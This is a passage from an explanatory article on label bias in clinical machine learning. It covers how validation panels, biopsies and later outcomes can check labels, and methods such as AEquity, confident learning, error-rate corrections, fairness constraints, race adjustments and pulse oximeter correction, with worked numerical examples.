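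These figures probably overstate how much the panel found because, as in chart review, nobody rechecked the cases on which everyone agreed. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (a study in Liberia) has the same weakness, since a senior specialist reviewed only the images that two optometrists had graded differently. If the specialist also reviewed a random sample of the images they graded the same way, this would show how often both optometrists were wrong.

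A panel leaves out patients whose images are too poor to grade. The study of the national screening programme excluded any image that either the algorithm or the grader marked as ungradable. Cataracts blur photographs of the retina and are more common in older people, so a panel may check a smaller share of older patients' labels.

Some panels conclude that many patients have no clear label. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had a radiologist and two trainees regrade 50 knee X-rays from a public collection for osteoarthritis. The readers did not see the original labels, a model's predictions or each other's grades. The researchers mixed in ten more images, including borderline cases, so that the readers would not expect every knee to be clearly healthy or clearly diseased.

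| Original label | Panel: healthy | Panel: indeterminate | Panel: diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (25) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Diseased (25) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The original labels may have missed disease, but the panel may also have been stricter. Its members gave higher grades on average than the original readers, and they agreed poorly with each other before their discussion (kappa was 0.38 for the yes-or-no question). Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel's labels are better.

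The choice of labels still changed the result of their experiment, in which 51 high school students labeled the X-rays with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when judged by the original labels (P = 0.002), but the rise from 78.4% to 80.8% under the panel's labels for the 27 clear images could be due to chance (P = 0.178). The benefit was also not significant when the researchers counted all the indeterminate knees as healthy, or all of them as diseased, so having fewer images does not fully explain the difference. An auditor could repeat a fairness comparison in the same two ways, since dropping patients with unclear diagnoses may remove many more from one group than from another.

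### Biopsies, blood samples and better scans

A panel can judge only what the chart or image shows. Macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, is hard to detect on an ordinary photograph, so Krause and colleagues used fatty deposits near the centre as a proxy. The problem remains in recent work. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, the reference standard was one ophthalmologist's reading of the same photographs the algorithm used, and the study did not grade macular oedema. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to evaluate eye-imaging software. Graders typically worked from the same image as the software, and only a small subset of the datasets used a clinical examination or more detailed photography instead. Seventeen percent of the datasets had only one grader each, and the number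 of graders was not reported for about a third.

Optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section, can reveal the swelling. But people who live far away or cannot take time off work are less likely to return for the extra scan. Some patients cannot have a particular scan, such as an MRI if they have certain metal implants. A delay between scans can also bias the comparison. If patients in group B wait six months for the second scan and patients in group A wait one month, more of the tumours found in group B will have appeared since the first scan, which will seem to have missed them.

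Biopsies and arterial blood samples provide evidence that a reviewer can't get from a photograph, but usually only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. A validation study limited to these patients can't measure label errors in everyone else. It may also include fewer people from one group, as can happen with arterial sampling, where testing rates differ by race. Biopsies can also be wrong, because the needle can miss a tumour and pathologists can disagree about a sample.

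Researchers sometimes confuse having an operation with having the disease. *Validity of ultrasound in predicting acute appendicitis among children* criticises an earlier study for mixing up children who had their appendix removed with children whose appendicitis was confirmed under the microscope, which made the earlier study's accuracy figures wrong.

If the test is safe, researchers can offer it to a random sample of patients instead of relying on doctors to choose whom to test. Some people will refuse, and they may differ from those who accept. In the East African survey, 19 of 244 pregnant participants declined the HIV test. They were younger and better educated on average, and a larger share of them reported exchanging sex for cash. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who declined, which changed the estimated prevalence only from 2.4% to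 2.5%. Such weights cannot correct for differences that the survey did not record.

### Waiting for later outcomes

A later diagnosis or death can reveal an illness that doctors missed, even if the patient was never tested. Schubert and colleagues used later heart attacks and other cardiac events to identify missed illness. But researchers lose track of patients who move, change insurer or go to another hospital, and poorer patients may do so more often.

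Later outcomes also depend on the care patients receive in the meantime. Suppose doctors miss heart disease in 100 patients in each of two groups, and 30 patients in each group would have a heart attack within a year without treatment. In group A, other doctors soon diagnose and treat half of the missed patients, which prevents their heart attacks. In group B, none of the missed patients are treated. The records would show about 15 heart attacks in group A and 30 in group B. A developer who checked the original labels against these records might conclude that doctors had missed twice as many cases in group B, although they had missed 100 in each group.

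The same labels can look more or less accurate depending on the reference standard. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition* found that administrative records identified 84% to 92% of the diabetes cases recorded in medical charts, but only 74% to 76% of those reported in patient surveys. Some survey respondents may have misremembered, and some diagnoses may have been missing from both the charts and the administrative records. If a developer checked one group's labels against charts and another's against a survey, the difference between the reference standards could look like label bias.

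The reference standard should also be independent of the model. Juni and colleagues suggest that if a model's image outlines score much higher against the reference than against expert outlines, and the scores vary much less, the reference probably resembles the model too closely to test it.

### Comparing labels with AEquity

Some methods look for biased labels before anyone collects better ones. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called AEquity, which helps developers choose between possible labels. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. For each group of patients with a given label, the researchers train the autoencoder on samples of increasing size, plot how the reconstruction error changes, and summarise the curve in one number. A higher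 number means the model needs more or better data to learn about those patients. If the number differs clearly between Black and white patients with the same label, the label may be selecting different kinds of patients in the two groups.

The researchers tested AEquity on the cost data from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, using 1,024 patients. When they defined high risk by total costs, AEquity's values for Black and white high-risk patients differed by 0.47, which corresponds to a difference of nearly 40% in the estimated sample size needed. When they defined it by active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results therefore supported using chronic conditions, the label that the original study had found to be fairer, and required only 3% of the data.

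However, a difference between groups does not prove that labels are wrong. Gulamali and colleagues also report label bias in a US health survey, where the results for Black and white participants differed by 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years. Records of whether someone died are rarely wrong, so these gaps probably reflect differences in which people died. Switching to five-year deaths to make the groups look more alike also changes what the model predicts.

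AEquity may also miss label bias. If clerks fail to record a random 40% of group B's cases, the recorded cases are still a representative sample of the group's ill patients. They resemble group A's recorded cases as closely as complete records would, so there is little difference to detect.

Gulamali and colleagues did not test for label bias in chest X-rays because they had no better labels for comparison. They acknowledge that once the method identifies distorted labels, somebody still has to collect accurate labels, and that the method can't establish the cause of the distortion without further information.

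### Searching for suspicious labels

Confident learning searches for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. Parikh and colleagues adapted it to outlines in images. They split the set of images into five parts and made predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four. A pixel is suspicious if the model confidently places it inside the object and the annotator placed it outside, or the reverse. Researchers can then compare the share of suspicious pixels between groups. The balance between the two kinds of suspicious pixel indicates whether annotators drew the outlines too large or too small.

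The researchers tested this on 30,000 photographs of faces by shrinking some of the women's outlines. The suspicious share for women rose from 3.1% when no outlines were shrunk to 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were. For men it stayed at about 3%. The method also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small.

An ordinary audit of the same images was misleading. When the researchers increased the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the measured accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

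Confident learning works less well when most of a group's labels are wrong. When all the women's outlines were too small, its signal weakened because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women. In a set of cell images, the share of one group's data flagged as suspicious stayed at about 10% even as the researchers replaced the group's tight outlines with looser ones.

Differences can also appear for other reasons. In photographs of skin lesions, the suspicious share was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed any labels. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, the model may have made more mistakes there, or the lesions may have been harder to see. Parikh and colleagues accept that their method can't separate these explanations without verified outlines.

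Confident learning could point to the wrong group in the running example. The section on learning label errors gave the scores of the ideal model that can tell the groups apart. With those scores, a "healthy" label is suspect if the patient's score is above 41%, the average for all patients recorded as ill.

| Recorded as healthy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 820 | 880 |
| Truly ill | 20 | 80 |
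| Suspicious | 116 (14%) | 52 (6%) |
| Suspicious and truly ill | 16 | 32 |

Group A has more than twice as many suspicious labels, although group B has four times as many missed cases. The model learned from the biased labels to give group B lower scores, so fewer of its missed cases look suspicious.

The list of suspicious patients is still a good place to start a review. In group B, 32 of the 52 patients on the list (62%) are truly ill, compared with 9% of everyone recorded as healthy. But before reviewers estimate an error rate, they also need to check a random sample of the other patients, who include the remaining 48 missed cases.

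### Reporting guidelines and regulation

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should report how they assessed the outcome that serves as the label, and whether they did so consistently across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment required judgement, they should also report the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. A study can meet these requirements without measuring how often its labels are wrong in each group.

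The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for possible bias, but the Act does not specify how to measure label errors. These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

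In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles for machine learning in medical devices. They recommend using the best available methods to establish a reference standard and understanding its limitations. A US federal rule issued in 2024 requires health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a search for such inputs might well have missed it.

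Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that US federal requirements are becoming narrower. Runquist advises hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors and offers model contract clauses. A hospital could use its contract to ask for the label's estimated sensitivity in each patient group and the number of charts that reviewers checked to estimate it.

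## Correcting labels, models and measurements

A developer who knows that the labels miss more illness in one group can choose another label, correct the model's scores or train the model differently. The hospital can also improve the measurements behind the labels. Most of these repairs depend on an assumption about how the errors arose, and some make predictions worse if that assumption is wrong.

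### Training on patients' pain

Sometimes a better label is already in the database. The hospital already had diagnoses, and retraining the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected for extra care. Replacing a label is harder when the obvious alternative is also doubtful.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis by Pierson and colleagues. Radiologists grade the disease on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress or physically demanding work, or from damage inside the knee that the grade misses.

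Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 people to predict how much pain each person reported in the X-rayed knee. They also trained it to predict radiologists' grades, which helped it learn medically meaningful features, but they used the predicted pain as its severity score. They then tested the network on 1,295 other people. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from radiologists and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score.

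| Share of the pain gap explained | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Between lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Between people without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade to decide whom to consider for a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether these extra operations would relieve pain.

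Reported pain is also an imperfect label. It is a biased measure of knee damage if people with equally damaged knees report different amounts of pain depending on their group. Grote and Keeling point out that the study treats reported pain as the ground truth and does not explain what causes the gap.

Stress and work could still explain the gap in pain even though the network's only input was the X-ray, because an X-ray can reveal more than the state of the knee. Suppose two groups have identical knees, and group B reports 10 points more pain because of stress. A network that can recognise the group from the image will predict 10 points more pain for group B, explaining the whole gap without having found any damage.

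Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes models trained on the same collection of knee X-rays to predict whether people avoided beer (AUC 0.73) or refried beans (AUC 0.63). The models relied on clues such as differences between clinics and X-ray machines. When the researchers tried to remove these clues, the models used others.

Pierson and colleagues checked for such shortcuts. Their score predicted pain within racial groups better than the radiologists' grade did. It also predicted which people with equal pain at the start would later be in severe pain. The score therefore reflects more than the patient's race, but these checks do not establish how much of the 43% comes from knee damage.

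In another experiment, the researchers trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned to associate being Black with pain. It explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse datasets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the improvement to diversity, and a network may well need data on Black patients' knees to learn what makes them hurt. But some of the improvement could also come from the networks recognising race, so a fifth is the safer rough estimate.

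The right target also depends on the decision. A knee replacement is meant to relieve pain, so reported pain is a sensible target for choosing patients, but it would be a poor one for a drug that slows the loss of cartilage. Grote and Keeling also consider that a network trained to predict pain might be less accurate for white patients. They accept this if the doctors who use it still make fair decisions, although they concede that the worry is speculative.

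### Dividing by the error rate

When no better label exists, a developer can use the error rates from a validation study to correct the model's scores. In the running example, a model that can distinguish the groups gives a patient with a true risk of 50% a score of 45% in group A and 30% in group B. Dividing each score by the label's sensitivity in that group gives 50% in both cases (0.45 / 0.90 and 0.30 / 0.60). With a treatment threshold of 40%, doctors would then treat 160 of the 200 ill patients in group B instead of 80. If the label also marks some healthy patients as ill, the developer can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to each score.

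The error rate is an estimate. A review of 500 charts put the label's sensitivity in group B between 50% and 70%, so the corrected score could be between 43% and 60%.

A bigger problem is that the division assumes the label misses the same share of every kind of ill patient in the group. Suppose the label instead catches every obvious case in group B but few of the others. It still catches 120 of 200, but the correction no longer works.

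| Patients in group B | Truly ill | Recorded as ill | True risk | Model's score | Score / 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 133% |
| 160 | 80 | 30 | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| 740 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

The corrected scores add up to the right total of 200 cases but assign too many of them to the obvious patients. The 160 patients in the second row stay below the treatment threshold, so the correction changes no decisions. A developer would notice a risk of 133%, but with milder clustering every score could look plausible.

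The remedy is to estimate the label's sensitivity separately for each kind of patient. In this example, the sensitivities would be 100%, 38% and 25%. This takes many more chart reviews, and the developer has to guess in advance which characteristics matter.

### Building the error rates into training

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, correct the training process instead of the finished scores. During training, a model incurs a penalty for each patient whose label it predicts badly. Write ℓ₁ for the penalty if the patient is ill and ℓ₀ for the penalty if the patient is healthy. Let s and c be the label's sensitivity and specificity in the patient's group. The corrected penalties are:

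- for a patient recorded as ill: (c × ℓ₁ − (1 − s) × ℓ₀) / (s + c − 1)
- for a patient recorded as healthy: (s × ℓ₀ − (1 − c) × ℓ₁) / (s + c − 1)

For example, suppose ten ill patients in group B have the same inputs, s is 0.6 and c is 1. The records list six of them as ill, and each of these has a penalty of (ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀) / 0.6, for a total of 10ℓ₁ − 4ℓ₀. The four recorded as healthy add 4ℓ₀. The corrected penalties therefore sum to 10ℓ₁, the same total that ten correct labels would give.

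Real patients match this calculation only on average, so the method needs enough data from each group. Like the division by 0.60, it assumes that within a group the errors depend only on whether the patient is ill.

For a second method, the developer needs to know only the sum of sensitivity and specificity, not each rate separately. The method subtracts from each patient's penalty the penalty for fitting the label of another patient, chosen at random from the same group. The proof that this recovers the right model assumes that half of each group is ill, and few diseases are that common.

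Wang and colleagues report that their methods improved both accuracy and fairness, but one of their formulas conflicts with their assumption that the label misses cases at random. To equalise the model's sensitivity across groups, they estimate its true sensitivity as s × measured sensitivity + (1 − s) × measured false positive rate, where s is the share of true cases that the label records. This implies that the model flags missed cases no more often than it flags anyone else recorded as healthy. If cases are missed at random, the model should flag them as often as it flags recorded cases.

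The difference is large in the earlier example of clerks who skip charts at random. The model's true sensitivity was 80% in both groups, but the formula gives 73% in group A and 53% in group B. A developer who used the formula would try to close a 20-point gap that does not exist.

### Letting software correct the labels

Other methods search the data for labels that look wrong and change them before training. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues compared six of these methods in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023). They took standard datasets, changed some labels in a way that depended on each person's group, corrected the labels with each method, and trained a model on the result.

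The method that restored the most original labels barely improved fairness. A clustering method, which gives each record the most common label among similar records, reduced the gap between groups the most but made predictions less accurate. The best compromise was a hybrid that starts with the records whose labels match the majority in their cluster, trains two different models on them, and settles a doubtful label only when both models agree.

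Software that corrects labels can get most of them right without making predictions fairer, because most labels are correct to begin with. In the running example, the records miss 100 cases among 2,000 patients, so software that changed nothing would have 95% of the labels right.

Correcting labels to match the majority is also risky when a label misses many cases. In group B, 160 patients have a true risk of 50%. If the label misses cases at random, the records list 48 of them as ill and 112 as healthy. Software that follows the majority would relabel those 48 as healthy, erasing correct diagnoses.

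These experiments don't closely resemble medical practice. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues often chose the group and the favourable outcome arbitrarily, and they used only a 50% threshold. They also found that three of the six methods inflated a model's AUC when the same method had corrected the test labels, so an audit still needs checked labels.

*GFLC* (2025) presents a newer method for correcting labels when errors depend on people's characteristics as well as their group, which is closer to how clinicians' errors arise. The method aims for demographic parity, meaning that the model should flag the same share of each group. This could create label errors if one group really has more disease.

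### A fairness constraint that recovers the right model

A developer can also add a fairness constraint to training, which forces the model to satisfy a chosen fairness measure. Such constraints usually reduce accuracy. But *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that if the labels are biased in a particular way, requiring equal sensitivity across groups can recover the most accurate model.

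In an invented example, groups A and B each have 200 high-risk patients, of whom 160 are ill, and 800 low-risk patients, of whom 160 are also ill. The best yes-or-no rule flags the high-risk patients in both groups. The labels are correct in group A but miss a random 40% of the cases in group B.

| | High risk, recorded as ill | High risk, recorded as healthy | Low risk, recorded as ill | Low risk, recorded as healthy |
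|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Group B | 96 | 104 | 96 | 704 |

In group B, more high-risk patients are now recorded as healthy than as ill. A model trained to minimize errors against these records will therefore flag nobody in group B.

Suppose the model must have equal measured sensitivity in both groups. Flagging the high-risk patients in both groups satisfies this constraint, since it finds 160 of 320 recorded cases in group A and 96 of 192 in group B, or 50% in each. A model that flags nobody in group B must also flag nobody in group A, which avoids 8 apparent mistakes in group B but adds 120 in group A. The model that makes the fewest apparent mistakes under the constraint is therefore the best rule.

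Blum and Stangl's proof needs several conditions:

- The two groups have the same rate of illness.
- The best model is equally accurate in both groups, and its mistakes occur at the same rate among the patients it flags and those it doesn't.
- The label misses cases at random in group B and never marks a healthy patient as ill.
- There is unlimited data, and enough of it comes from group A. In the example, the constraint would fail if group B were more than 15 times as large as group A.

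The result also depends on choosing the right constraint. If the model had to have equal false positive rates as well, the best rule would violate that requirement. Many of the ill patients it flags in group B have no recorded diagnosis, so they are counted as false positives. Its apparent false positive rate is 13% (104 of 808) in group B and 6% (40 of 680) in group A.

Reweighting would also recover the best rule here. It counts each recorded case in group B about twice during training, which makes cases equally common in both groups. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when some of group B's patients are also missing from the data, whereas the constraint on sensitivity can still work.

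*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the best model is itself fair and robust. This condition is hard to meet in medicine because, when one group has more illness than another, the most accurate model often has a different sensitivity in each. A fairness constraint would then rule out that model even if every label were correct.

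### When the constraint does harm

False positives in the labels can cause the same equal-sensitivity constraint to harm patients. Suppose the labels in group B miss 80 of the 200 ill patients and mark 60 of the 800 healthy patients as ill. A model that correctly flags 80% of ill patients in both groups, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, will flag 96 + 6 = 102 of the 180 patients recorded as ill in group B. Its measured sensitivity there is 57%, compared with 80% in group A. One way to satisfy the constraint is to reduce sensitivity in group A to 57%, but the model would then miss another 47 ill patients in group A without helping anyone in group B.

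Wang and colleagues produced this kind of harm in a dataset on income. They reversed a random 30% of the women's labels, in both directions, and left the men's unchanged. They then trained one model without a constraint and another constrained to have equal sensitivity for men and women.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
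| False positive rate | 53% | 78% | 47% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% | 80% | 73% |

The model reached near-equal sensitivity by saying yes to almost everyone. Men lost the most accuracy, although their labels were correct.

A constraint can also leave the model unchanged. If the model misses the same patients as the label, its measured sensitivity may already be equal in both groups.

Requiring equal sensitivity across groups is promising when omissions are random. But omissions in medical records are rarely random, and the positive result comes from a mathematical proof, not a trial on patients. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, such constraints lowered performance in every group.

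### Telling the model which group a patient belongs to

Parikh and colleagues found that fairness constraints, standard corrections for noisy labels, and attempts to hide the group from the model all failed to close the accuracy gap between groups when one group's image outlines were biased. Giving the model each image's group as an input worked better. During training, the model learns how the outlines differ between groups. For predictions, the input is set to the group with the cleaner labels for every image. At the highest level of label bias they tested, this reduced the accuracy gap from 21.0% to 8.9%.

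In the running example, a patient in group B with a true risk of 50% would score 45% instead of 30%, the same as a patient in group A with that risk. The developer doesn't need to know either error rate, only which group has the better labels. Parikh and colleagues recommend that experts first check which group that is. The method also assumes that the same inputs mean the same thing in both groups. If women and men have different heart attack symptoms, treating every woman as a man would create new errors.

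Including race in a model can also help when the labels are accurate but the inputs are flawed. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern US. A family history of colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but a model can use that information only if it is recorded. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants, and more Black participants said they did not know their family history. Yet colorectal cancer was slightly more common among Black participants over the next ten years (1.5% compared with 1.3%).

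The researchers built one model without race and another that included race and let family history count differently for Black and white participants. In the second model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for white participants but by only 1.02 for Black participants. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Including race brought the predictions for both groups closer to the actual rates. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The overall AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, hardly changed, rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

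Missing family histories probably explain only part of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a family history, which raises their risk from 1% to 3%. If the records include a random 50 of those histories, the people without a recorded history have a risk of 1.1%. People with a recorded history still have 2.7 times that risk, so random omissions alone could not make recorded history useless as a predictor. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute, along with unequal screening and access to care. Their results held up when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer and when they added income, education and insurance to the model.

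Many doctors object to using race at all. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports criticisms that race-based adjustments generally lack a sound scientific basis and can reinforce harmful stereotypes.

The cancer model raised Black participants' estimated risk to match the cancers that occurred, unlike the old kidney equation, which made Black patients look healthier. But it relies on accurate cancer records. If doctors had missed more cancers in Black participants, adding race could have made the model underestimate their risk. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustments may not help when the label is biased. In the experiment on medical costs described earlier, adding race made costs equal across groups but widened the gap in illness.

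A developer who is considering race as an input has to check the labels first. A hospital could reduce the need for race as an input by asking every patient about their family history and recording when the patient doesn't know it.

### Why shifting the oximeter reading is not enough

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings seems a simple way to correct pulse oximeters. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* describes the long and controversial history of correcting the output of medical devices, including spirometers, by race. There is also a statistical objection to doing this for oximeters.

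*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) analysed about 218,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements from US intensive care units. The oximeters read too high by an average of 2.6 points for Black patients and 1.6 points for white patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, exceeding 10 points in 8.1% of their measurements, compared with 4.9% for white patients.

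Subtracting a constant from an oximeter's readings can correct their average error but cannot reduce their scatter. Suppose ill patients have a true oxygen saturation of 87% and healthy patients 90%, and an alarm sounds at 88% or below. If the oximeter is exact, the alarm sounds for every ill patient and no healthy ones. Now suppose that in another group the oximeter reads 3 points too high half the time and 3 points too low the other half. The average error is zero, but ill patients read 84% or 90%, and healthy patients read 87% or 93%. The alarm therefore misses half the ill patients and sounds for half the healthy ones. Subtracting 3 points from every reading would catch all the ill patients, but the alarm would still sound for half the healthy ones. Adding 3 points would end the false alarms but still miss half the ill patients.

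The hospital data show the same trade-off. The researchers defined low oxygen as an arterial saturation below 88% and tried different alarm levels for the oximeter.

| | Alarm below | Low oxygen detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black patients | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the alarm level by two points for Black patients nearly equalised detection but increased the difference in false alarms. For Asian patients, a one-point shift brought both rates close to those for white patients, although there were about 20 times fewer measurements.

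Patwari and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra scatter. Melanin absorbs light, so a weaker signal reaches the sensor and random noise has more effect. The category "Black" also covers a wide range of skin tones, and the average error may differ among them. Measuring each patient's skin tone could help with the second problem but would not strengthen the signal. Some of the scatter may also reflect real changes in oxygen, because the two measurements were up to ten minutes apart, although the results were similar with a limit of five minutes.

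### Better devices, shared definitions and equal testing

Correcting scores takes little work once a validation study exists. In the running example, reviewing the 500 charts takes about 250 hours, after which developers only have to divide the scores by 0.60. They can also apply such corrections to records from years ago. But the corrections help only patients whose doctors use the corrected model. If an oximeter shows 92% for a patient whose saturation is 90%, the nurse still sees 92%, and the wrong reading still enters every other dataset.

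Better devices help patients directly and improve the data for all later models. They have to reduce scatter as well as the average error, and hospitals have to buy enough of them to replace the old ones. The laser oximeters described earlier are promising.

Shared definitions take much less work when the database stores the original measurements. A research team can apply one definition of sepsis to every hospital's records, just as it can recalculate old kidney results with one equation. The main work is agreeing on the definition and finding the same variables in each hospital's system. Recalculation cannot fill in missing data, such as a blood culture that nobody took or a symptom that nobody recorded.

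Equal testing addresses those missing results, but every test costs money and some carry risks. In an earlier example, doctors found 180 cases among the 500 patients they tested in group A, and 120 among the 250 they tested in group B. Suppose testing another 250 patients in group B would find 60 more cases. The hospital would pay for about four tests per additional case, and those 60 patients could receive treatment as well as a correct label. That may be worthwhile for a blood test, but not for an invasive procedure such as cardiac catheterization.

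People at equal risk should be tested at equal rates across groups, since matching the groups' overall testing rates could mean many unnecessary tests for healthy people. When testing everyone at a given risk is too expensive, testing a random sample can still give the error rate for a statistical correction, and imputation methods can estimate some of the remaining missing results.

Better measurements also make old corrections wrong. Suppose new oximeters raise the label's sensitivity in group B from 60% to 90%, and the developer retrains the model on the new records but keeps dividing its scores by 0.60. The model would give a patient with a true risk of 50% a score of 0.90 × 50% = 45%, which the old correction would raise to 45% / 0.60 = 75%. The developer therefore has to re-estimate the error rates whenever the hospital changes its devices, definitions or testing rules.
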